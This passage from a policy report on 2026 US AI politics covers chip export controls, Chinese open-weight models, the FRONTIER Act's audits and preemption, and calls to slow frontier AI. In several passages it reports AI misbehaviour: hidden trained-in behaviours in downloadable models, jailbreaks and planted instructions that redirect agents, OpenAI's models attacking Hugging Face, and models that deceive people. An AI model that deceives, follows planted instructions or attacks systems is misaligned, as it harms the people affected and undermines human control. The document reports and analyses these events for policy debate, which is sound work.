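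Senators from both parties were unconvinced. Scott said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Warren wanted to know why the government had let Huang put profit ahead of security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee also planned to question Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick together. The two reportedly disagreed about chip exports (China Money Network, 2026, *China Chip Controls Put Nvidia Leadership and U.S. Policy Under Congressional Scrutiny*).

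Huang's admission is a strong argument for tracking chips, because it means the seller's own checks failed. It is less relevant to whether Nvidia should sell H200s legally. He could argue that legal sales reduce the demand for smuggled chips, though a buyer who wants a Blackwell may not settle for an H200.

### The 2026 defense bill

The hearings helped the chip bills, but senators had agreed to most of this months before. By July 2026 they planned to put AI OVERWATCH, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act into the Senate's defense bill. The MATCH Act would press allies such as the Netherlands to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, and apply American controls to their companies if they refused. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that the Chinese embassy objected to "inserting negative content about China" into the bill and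 warned of damage to global supply chains. The Senate then put off the defense bill until after the midterm elections.

*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leaders of both chambers later agreed to include the three measures, and that Tim Scott gave the last approval needed on the day of Huang's public testimony. A senior House Republican released the resulting bill of more than 4,000 pages on December 8. According to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026), the bill would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips, require businesses to track their chips, and enact the MATCH Act. The House could have voted on it as soon as that week.

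Chris McGuire, who worked on Biden's National Security Council, said that negotiators had softened the MATCH Act but that it would still stop sales of several critical tools to China. He also said that the text would ban Blackwell exports to China for 18 months and require a license for remote access to AI chips. Through remote access, a Chinese company can rent restricted chips in a Malaysian data center without importing any.

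The bill would largely preserve Trump's H200 decision. Washington would keep considering H200 sales case by case, and Congress would write the limit Trump set into law for at least 18 months. Banks presented this as a way to "reinforce President Trump's policy," which probably made it easier for Republicans to support a bill that began as a rebuke to the president. It also helps explain why chip controls got into the defense bill a year after preemption and GAIN AI failed to get in.

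### American companies that use Chinese models

China also exports AI to the United States, mostly as free downloads. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), they found that startups and large companies are adopting the models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customize. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, a popular coding tool. The chairmen consider this use a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They recommend keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models as an alternative.

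Unlike in the TikTok case, a company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers does not have to send any data to the model's developer. But the developer might have trained the model to behave differently in certain situations, which is very hard to detect by inspecting the weights. Weak safeguards are a better documented problem. When CAISI tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025, the most secure one complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests after testers applied a common trick for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. The tested models are now old, but anyone can still download them.

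The chairmen's recommendation on federal contracts, like Trump's order on "woke AI," is fairly safe from legal challenge. A general ban on downloading Chinese models would be harder to defend. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad. A court might see model weights as closer to software than to a magazine, but users would have at least a plausible First Amendment claim.

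Opponents of safety rules also cite the popularity of Chinese models. They argue that if Congress makes it slower or more expensive to release an open-weight model in the United States, users will download a Chinese one instead. The rule would then reduce American influence without making anyone safer, since a criminal could use the Chinese model too. This is one of the more persuasive forms of the race argument, because switching models takes little effort and border inspections can't stop a download. Huang told the Senate that open models also help researchers examine and improve AI's safety.

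But American companies chose Chinese models for their price and quality when no federal safety law applied to American ones, so the lack of regulation has not been enough to keep them on American models. The argument also depends on which models a rule covers. Many of the models a startup would customize are far too small to fall under SB 53. The largest American models, if released, could give criminals abilities that no downloadable Chinese model yet provides. A testing rule limited to the largest models would reduce that danger for as long as the United States stays ahead, without affecting most of the market.

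### Using the lead for safety

Some people who worry about catastrophic risk support chip controls as a way to give the United States a longer lead over China, and so more time to be careful. If China is close behind, any delay for testing could let it overtake the United States. Amodei makes this argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He would deny authoritarian countries chips and chipmaking equipment for a few years, so that democracies could develop powerful AI more carefully and still do so first. Laws and industry standards would meanwhile restrain competition among companies inside the democracies.

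The race argument's second premise is that rules slow American developers. On this argument, whether that is a reason to reject a rule depends on how long the delay is compared with the American lead. Axios reported in May 2026 that a Commerce Department analysis had estimated that a leading DeepSeek model was about eight months behind the best American ones. A 90-day review like the one in Mitt Romney's bill would shorten that lead by three months at most. The delays would not add up from one model to the next, because a developer can train its next model during the review. If chip controls added a year to the lead, they would more than make up for the delay.

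However, the chip bills don't require American companies to use the time for safety. OpenAI's closest rivals are Anthropic and Google, so it has little reason to slow down when a Chinese company falls further behind. Amodei's plan therefore needs domestic rules as well as export controls, but many Republicans who vote for the controls oppose the rules. A lawmaker could reasonably support the controls just to win the race, and Banks's "victory strategy" suggests some do.

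Smuggling makes the US lead shorter than the export limits imply. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. The range is so wide that nobody can be very confident about how well the controls work. Tracking would help only with chips sold from now on, not those already in China.

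Chinese production may matter more in the long run. Huawei still makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, but each American restriction gives Chinese companies another reason to buy from Huawei. Supporters of the controls reply that Beijing was trying to replace foreign chips long before 2022, and that Chinese factories still depend on foreign equipment, which is why the MATCH Act targets it. They also argue that if the most dangerous period in AI development comes within the next few years, delaying China by that long would be valuable even if it eventually caught up.

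The controls could also provoke retaliation. In September 2025 Washington extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Beijing responded in October with broad controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for chips and weapons. After Trump and Xi met at the end of that month, both governments suspended their measures for a year. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a country would probably go further and sabotage a rival's AI projects if it saw the rival approaching decisive superiority. All three favor keeping chips from hostile users, but their argument implies that a very long American lead could be dangerous in itself.

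A hostile relationship would also make it harder to agree on limits for the most dangerous systems. Bessent counters that China is willing to discuss AI safety because the United States is ahead. The Chip Security Act might eventually help with an agreement on limits, since chips that can prove what kind of work they are doing could let each country check the other's compliance. But China would have to trust chips with features ordered by the US government, and its regulator was already suspicious of the H20.

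## The FRONTIER Act and the trade of safety duties for preemption

Chip controls have won support in both parties partly because they impose no duties on the companies that build AI models. In 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan proposed a law that would put safety duties on frontier developers and, in exchange, stop states from imposing their own. They published a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, on June 4. On July 23 they introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which would block state laws on fewer subjects. In November Trahan released a revision, without Obernolte, that would let states keep their stronger laws.

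### The bargain in the June draft

Both sponsors sit on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles most technology bills, and served on a bipartisan AI task force that Obernolte co-chaired, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). But Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium, while Trahan wanted more oversight of AI. LawAI, a legal think tank, described their draft as a true bipartisan compromise that "everyone hates."

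The draft would have given Republicans and AI companies a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, though states could still have regulated how people use the models. In return, Democrats would have gotten federal duties on catastrophic risk. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish a safety framework much like the one California's SB 53 requires. The draft also used California's threshold for a catastrophe and set fines of up to $1 million a day.

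Most of these duties already applied in California, so the draft offered Democrats less than it seems. The main addition was outside auditing. The draft required twice-yearly audits of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). It would also have written CAISI into law and given it $100 million a year for three years, FedScoop reported, although the center's standards would have stayed voluntary.

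Trahan's office published a list of the affected state laws and said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized," but Roll Call noted that the draft did not distinguish this from preemption. California would also have lost part of its law on marking AI-generated content, as well as its law on training data summaries, which xAI was challenging in court. This would have given xAI most of what it wanted without settling whether the training data law was constitutional. On speech itself, the draft only ordered the study that the Cato Institute considered too weak.

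In their main statements, the sponsors appealed to American leadership without naming China. Obernolte said the draft "ensures the United States continues to lead the world in AI." Trahan said it would meet the challenges of AI "without smothering American innovation" and position the country to set the global standard. Both treated leadership as a reason to keep the duties light, whereas the race argument is usually used to oppose any new duties.

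The three-year limit made the offer easier for Democrats to accept. If the federal duties proved weak, states could act again in 2029, and the approaching deadline would pressure Congress to improve the law. The moratorium created no such pressure. But the limit doesn't fit the race argument well. If differing state laws would make the United States lose its lead over China, they would still do so in 2029, unless the race is over by then or Congress renews the ban.

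### Opposition to the June draft

The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. Labor unions and consumer advocates opposed it too, and safety groups that might have welcomed the new duties objected to preempting state laws. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would make federal rules a maximum for state protections instead of a minimum. His group began running advertisements in Trahan's home state before she published the text. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts."

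LawAI also thought Congress should not pass the draft as written. Unlike Carson, it favored the basic trade and said a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

Supporters of the trade could reply that states were mostly copying one another. Illinois has since joined California and New York in enacting a frontier safety law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and all three rely on disclosure, safety frameworks and incident reports. If states were only going to pass more laws like these, Democrats would lose little by pausing them and would gain nationwide audits.

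Events soon favored Carson's side of this argument. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face the month after the draft came out, and that by September California legislators were working on AI safety bills that covered audits. States were starting to go further than SB 53, and the draft would have stopped them until 2029.

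Opposition also came from those who wanted less regulation. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) listed industry groups among the critics, along with labor and civil society. The White House had been skeptical of any approach that imposed strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). A company that opposed all regulation had reason to dislike the trade, since the federal duties might outlast the protection from state laws.

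Still, opponents of state laws had few alternatives. Jung (2026), of the free-market group TechFreedom, argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that preemption would require a bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of the federal government involved. Trump's executive order against state laws had not changed that.

### What changed in July

The 74-page FRONTIER Act deals only with frontier models and leaves out the draft's provisions on the workforce, education and research. The two versions compare as follows.

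| | Great American AI Act draft (June) | FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (July) |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | The same amounts, from a single incident |
| Developers with the main duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI |
| Outside checks | Audits of the largest developers twice a year | A yearly audit, plus an assessment of the very largest developers at least every six months |
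| Enforcement | Fines of up to $1 million a day | The same fines, and emergency orders to suspend a model |
| Whistleblowers | Legal protection across the industry | No protection |
| Speech | A study by the commerce secretary | No provision |
| State laws | Three-year ban on laws that specifically regulate model development | Permanent ban on state rules about disclosure, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk |

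The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists almost the same kinds of incident as SB 53, with the same exclusion for public information, but adds help with cyber weapons to the list.

The FRONTIER Act would require every company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish a report on the model when releasing it, and to tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident within 72 hours. California requires a report on a loss of control only if it leads to injury or death, but the Act has no such condition. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack within 72 hours. After the attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

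Larger developers would also have to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year. The law would count a developer's spending as well as its revenue, which matters because an AI company can spend billions before it sells much. A new under secretary of commerce could raise these thresholds but not lower them. This is a weakness because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing power, so a future model that is dangerous but cheap to train might not be covered.

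The under secretary would be the bill's most important official, yet the commerce secretary could fill the post without Senate confirmation. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the other under secretaries of commerce all need confirmation. The bill does not mention CAISI.

### How the audits and emergency orders would work

The yearly audit would check whether a developer follows its own framework, so a company could pass by promising little. To prevent this, the under secretary would set minimum requirements for the frameworks. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire an independent verification organization, a private assessor with a federal license, to judge whether their precautions are good enough.

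The bill treats precautions as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This standard is permissive. Suppose an assessor thinks a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people, or 1,000 expected deaths. The model could pass if the assessor also expects it to save 2,000 lives through medical research. The bill also doesn't define what counts as a benefit, so a developer could argue that staying ahead of China is one. An assessor who agreed could accept a more dangerous model because a Chinese competitor was close behind.

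The bill penalizes developers that refuse access or mislead the government, though failing the assessment would not by itself lead to a fine. A developer would have to say within 14 days what it will do about an assessor's recommendations, but it could respond inadequately and keep selling the model. The assessor would give its opinion of the response, and the developer would have to publish a redacted copy of the assessment, so customers and investors might press the developer to do more.

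Assessors would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they had committed willful misconduct. Without this protection, few organizations would want the job, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But immunity also gives assessors less reason to be careful, and the developer hires its own assessor. The main safeguard is that the under secretary would have to revoke an assessor's license if models it approved turned out not to meet the standard.

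Under the FRONTIER Act, an assessor would have 72 hours after finding an imminent catastrophic risk to tell the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use, whereas S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, could only hold back a release. A first order would last up to 45 days, and the developer could demand a hearing at which the Commerce Department would have to justify it. Later orders would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew them only by finding again that the danger was imminent. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, and people who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

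The bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This provision should appeal to people worried about political abuse of safety powers. When the Trump administration used export controls against Anthropic's models, officials gave no public explanation. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary would have to publish the reasons for any order lasting more than 45 days, though with redactions for security and trade secrets.

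The protection has two gaps. Officials could still use export controls if they gave a different reason, such as a model's military value to an enemy. Courts could hear only constitutional claims against the first order until a final order replaced it. Forty-five days is a long time for a company that earns most of its money from a new model in the months after release.

### China and speech in the July bill

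The FRONTIER Act does not mention China, and its sponsors again spoke only of leadership in general. In Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Trahan said the bill would protect the public "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive."

Two provisions would still affect Chinese companies. Large private developers would have to tell the Commerce Department who owns 5 percent or more of them, which would reveal any Chinese investor above that threshold. The duties also apply to any developer operating in American commerce, wherever it is based. If Alibaba offered a large enough model to American customers, it would have to publish a risk report as OpenAI does. On paper, this answers the complaint that safety rules bind only American companies, but the Justice Department would struggle to collect a fine from a company in Hangzhou, and an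 emergency order could not recall an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

The bill has no free speech provision either, although it raises much the same compelled speech question as SB 53, because developers would have to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk. They could redact sensitive material and would not be punished for reasonable statements made in good faith, and both limits should help the government defend the law. Large developers would also need to register before building or running a frontier model. But the department could not refuse a registration on safety grounds, so the requirement is far less vulnerable than licensing to a prior restraint objection.

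### A narrower but permanent block on state laws

The July bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the bill targets. California's training data law would probably survive, because it isn't about catastrophic risk. States could also keep laws on children's safety, laws on their own use of AI, and general laws that don't single out AI developers. State attorneys general could enforce the federal duties.

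However, the ban would no longer expire after three years. The June version would have left states free to write broad new laws in 2029. Under the July version, Democrats could protect more state laws right away but would need another act of Congress to restore the ones they gave up.

Under the ban, states would have to stop enforcing their laws as soon as the president signed the bill, but developers would have a year to publish their federal safety frameworks, and the department would have 180 days to set up a system for incident reports. In the meantime, there might be no law requiring a developer to follow the framework it had published for California. Congress could easily fix this by delaying preemption until the federal duties begin.

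A court could also create a gap. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, another LessWrong post, calls it "a bold bet" to displace named state laws when the federal version might not survive judicial review. If judges struck down the federal disclosures as compelled speech but left the ban on state laws in place, neither the states nor the federal government would have a disclosure rule. The bill has no clause for this case.

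Read literally, the ban also misses the state laws that would worry developers most. It covers rules on disclosing risk to the public, the government or an auditor, and it would stop a state from requiring approval before a release. But it does not clearly cover a law that directly forbids unsafe models, like the one New York's legislature first passed. Developers could argue in court that such a law conflicts with the federal system, and they might win. Still, if the ban was meant to keep differing state rules from slowing American companies, it is strange to block reporting rules, which hardly differ between states, and leave room for rules on safety itself.

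Safety groups preferred the new version. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI called it the strongest AI safety proposal to date and credited the sponsors with responding to feedback. AVERI promotes independent audits of AI, which are at the center of the bill, so its enthusiasm is not surprising. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to preemption and to the lack of protection for whistleblowers. Employees could report an incident confidentially to the under secretary, but the bill would not stop their employer from firing them for it.

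### No vote, and a revision without Obernolte

The House referred H.R. 9925 to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee. Subramanyam hoped for a September markup, in which a committee amends a bill and votes on it. On September 9, OpenAI urged members of Congress to pass "foundational AI safety legislation," and a week later Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026).

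None of this had brought the FRONTIER Act to a vote by September, even in committee, so members had not voted down its terms. LegiScan's *US HB9925* still listed the bill as pending that month in the Energy and Commerce Committee, where both main sponsors sit and Obernolte's party had the majority. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that committees had approved 11 other AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17.

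Under Trahan's November revision, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would still oversee evaluations by independent verification organizations, and the government could still block dangerous models. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) consider the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three main frontier AI bills before Congress, because it has no binding federal safety standards. Like the other two (the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act), it does not preempt stronger state laws.

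Without binding federal standards, the case for keeping state laws is strong. If California decided that a model needed a particular safeguard, a federal law that sets no safeguards of its own would be a poor reason to stop the state from requiring it. The revision makes the federal rules the floor that Carson wanted. Developers would get some consistency, since states might accept the federal reports, but a state could still demand more.

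They would also lose their main reason to support the bill, and so would Obernolte. He is not formally a sponsor of the revision, though Trahan has said the two are still talking. To get a single national standard, he had backed federal safety duties that many in his party disliked. The revision kept most of those duties but dropped the standard, which probably explains why he has not signed on.

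### China or party strength

The China argument helps explain why Republicans wanted preemption, but it explains much less about how the bill changed. In July, the sponsors spared some state laws that they had proposed to block seven weeks earlier. Fear of falling behind China gave them no reason to do so, and control of Congress had not changed. The best explanation is that Trahan could not persuade enough Democrats and safety groups to accept the June terms, and Obernolte needed their support because of the Senate's 60-vote rule.

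By the November revision, Democrats had much less reason to trade because they had won the midterm elections. They will control Congress from January, so Trahan no longer needs a Republican partner to get a hearing for her bill. Between July and November, no comparable change in the rivalry with China made conflicting state laws less of a handicap.

Growing alarm about AI is another possible cause. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Americans were debating that month whether to slow down frontier AI development. Alarm may well have made Democrats less willing to give up state laws, but it would also have been a reason to add binding federal standards, which the revision lacks.

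All three versions regulate lightly, exempting smaller developers from the main duties or requiring no routine approval before a release. Ordinary concern about burdening companies is enough to explain these limits, since California wrote similar ones into SB 53 without mentioning China. They could also be a concession to the race argument, as both sponsors talked about competitiveness.

Preemption could easily return. Democrats will still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and Trump can veto a bill that doesn't preempt state laws. Trahan's revision is best understood as an opening offer. If she and Obernolte reach another agreement, it will probably block some state laws again, and Democrats will have more leverage to demand binding safety standards in return.

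## The September 2026 call to slow AI down, and whether the United States could

By September 2026, much of the alarm in Congress about AI came from the people who build it. Within a week, a researcher quit Anthropic in protest, the company's chief executive called for slower development, and two of his main rivals agreed. President Trump answered that the United States had to stay ahead of China. Bills such as the FRONTIER Act would mostly require companies to report on their work and let outsiders check it, which need not take long. The case for slowing development itself depends much more on whether the argument about racing China is right.

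### Warnings from inside the companies

The calls began in late July, after OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. The signers included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the attack had forced his company to pause model training. He added that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

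Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic after three years as a researcher, went further. He wrote on X on September 8 that AI companies were gambling with people's lives and that the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. About 100 million people saw his posts, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). His reply is better evidence for Coxon's warning than the size of the audience, because Hubinger leads the work needed to solve the problem and had little to gain by admitting this.

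### Amodei's plan and its limit

Four days after Coxon's posts, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other was the group of AI agents that had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, hundreds of times California's threshold for a catastrophe.

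Amodei wanted each company to let outside evaluators work inside it with an employee's access, as some banks do with government supervisors, and he immediately committed Anthropic to this. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, though he did not ask them to stop training models. He expected legal obstacles to such an agreement, probably because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify compliance.

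He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behavior from them. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study that behavior directly. He believed even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

But Amodei wrote that a slowdown by democracies should be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). If democracies slowed by more than that, he argued, Chinese projects would pull ahead and run the risks that American companies were trying to prevent. Even if nothing went wrong, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with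 AI-driven drones. To protect the lead, Amodei wanted better security at AI companies and a crackdown on Chinese companies that train their models on the outputs of American models, as well as the export controls he already supported.

Amodei therefore accepts most of the race argument. He agrees with Trump that a Chinese lead would be dangerous and that China might not slow down. But Trump wants to keep the American lead as large as possible, while Amodei would give up some of it for safety.

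He wants a year or two of extra time, but the Commerce Department estimated in May that a leading Chinese model was only about eight months behind. By his own rule, the United States could get the rest of that time only by lengthening its lead or persuading China to slow down as well. He therefore calls for both export controls and diplomacy, although the controls make the diplomacy harder.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race makes the risks worse but objected to letting the industry police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that every company observed would tend to keep the leader in front, so a call for one is the kind of request Vance told governments to distrust in his Paris speech. The suspicion is reasonable, but Anthropic's interests are not evidence of how dangerous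 AI is. Outside evaluators would also make it harder for Anthropic to evade its own rules.

### The replies in Washington

Altman and Elon Musk agreed with Amodei that weekend. Altman asked the government to help coordinate a slowdown and said that Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety.

On September 13, a reporter asked Trump whether the industry should slow down. He said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins," according to ChinaTechNews' *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). He said "we can put guardrails" on AI but didn't name any, and he blamed the warnings on "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen." The next day he posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and called the alarm a "hoax,"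 Roll Call reported.

Trump gave two separate reasons there. If he is right that the disasters won't happen, the United States has no reason to slow down, even without competition from China. If he is wrong, his case depends on his other reason, the claim about winning, which must be true and must outweigh a real danger.

David Sacks, the White House adviser, told the executives that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it." They do set the pace, as he said, and Anthropic could slow down tomorrow. But a company that slows down alone loses customers to competitors, and companies that agree to slow down together may end up in court. The executives were asking the government to help with this problem.

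House Speaker Mike Johnson took a position between Trump's and Amodei's. He wanted "some safety measures" so that AI "doesn't run away," and proposed one big meeting with industry leaders, but he called losing the edge over China a national security threat. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, wanted Congress to act so that the country could slow AI development. Neither described a specific rule.

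### Beijing's reply and the Trump–Xi meeting

Chinese officials treated the American debate as an attack on China. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on September 14 that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper sound global governance of AI, according to *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. In the same newspaper, the telecom analyst Ma Jihua predicted that no company would really slow down because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running" (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*).

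Many people in China read Amodei's essay the same way. Its proposal to slow down only by the length of the American lead, and to deny China chips in the meantime, would require China to accept second place. Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek engineer, drew wide attention by comparing Anthropic's possession of advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies.

Despite this hostility, Beijing had its own concerns about AI. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for more government oversight that week and described AI as a direct threat to the Communist Party's control, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA said in the same report that Chinese safety researchers were very concerned about cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

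Trump and Xi met at the White House on September 24. Xi said that AI "must be kept under human control" and that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). He proposed continuing their dialogue on AI and jointly preventing its misuse. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed to set up an AI safety channel. Amodei later described it as a hotline for reporting incidents and praised the White House for it. The White House also said that the leaders would call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

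A hotline could stop a runaway AI agent from causing a military crisis if it lets one government quickly tell the other that an attack was an accident, but it would not slow AI development. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before they signed their first treaty limiting nuclear missiles. Before the summit, Triolo predicted that an AI agreement was "a long way" off, because the United States and China did not yet agree on which models to test or how.

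### How far ahead the United States is

The American lead appears small when measured by the quality of its models. Qi reported that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the overall performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, and that models from the two countries had traded places at the top of various rankings since early 2025. JPMorgan analysts wrote that Chinese open-weight models released in the summer of 2026, such as Kimi K3, had "landed close to the US capability frontier" while costing much less to run.

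A gap of 2.7 percent is hard to interpret because two models can score nearly the same on a test that has become easy for both and still differ greatly on long, difficult tasks. The Commerce Department's figure of about eight months is more useful for the race argument because it gives the lead in time, which a slowdown would use up. But it was an estimate for one DeepSeek model in May. It may also understate the lead, since American companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, or overstate it if Chinese companies do the same.

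The US lead in computing power is much larger. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, estimates that China has about one-tenth as much computing power as the United States. Anthropic considers computing power the most important ingredient for developing frontier models and says democracies have a substantial lead in it.

If China has a tenth of the computing power and is only eight months behind, following must take much less computing power than leading. A follower knows which methods worked, so it can skip the failed experiments, and it can also copy the leader's work. The computing gap may matter more if AI systems do most AI research, since a company with ten times the chips could run about ten times as many automated researchers.

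### What a 45-day review would cost

Nobody has measured well how much safety rules slow American developers. SB 53 has applied to them since January 2026, and Amodei wrote that progress became drastically faster that summer. This suggests that publishing frameworks and reporting incidents slows developers too little to notice, though it doesn't prove that the law causes no delay. Accidents can also delay companies, as when OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face attack.

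A mandatory review could shorten the US lead over China by more. Suppose the government took 45 days to review each frontier model before release, a period discussed in the Senate's talks on an AI bill. Suppose also that an American company finishes a model every six months and that China matches each one eight months after the company would have released it without a review. The effect on the lead depends on whether the company can work on its next model during the review.

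| American model | Release with no review | Release if work continues during reviews | Release if work stops during reviews | Chinese equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Month 6 | Month 7.5 | Month 7.5 | Month 14 |
| 2 | Month 12 | Month 13.5 | Month 15 | Month 20 |
| 4 | Month 24 | Month 25.5 | Month 30 | Month 32 |
| 6 | Month 36 | Month 37.5 | Month 45 | Month 44 |

If work continues during the review, the schedule slips only once, by a month and a half, and the lead falls from 8 months to 6.5 and stays there. If work stops during the review, the company loses another month and a half with every model, and China releases the equivalent of the sixth American model a month before the Americans do.

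Most proposals for reviews before release are closer to the case in which work continues. But if recursive self-improvement means that each model does much of the work of building its successor, a rule that kept a company from using a new model internally until its review was over would delay every later model. Such rules would therefore be the most likely to use up the US lead, but they would also be the most useful for preventing a loss of control, which can happen before a model is released.

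The effect on the US lead also depends on how long each review lasts. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic already has a 14-day version of a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. If a similar limit delayed six models by 14 days each, the delays would total less than three months, and the United States would still be more than five months ahead. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Congress write a speed limit into law, although he still considered a full pause of AI development "both infeasible and undesirable."

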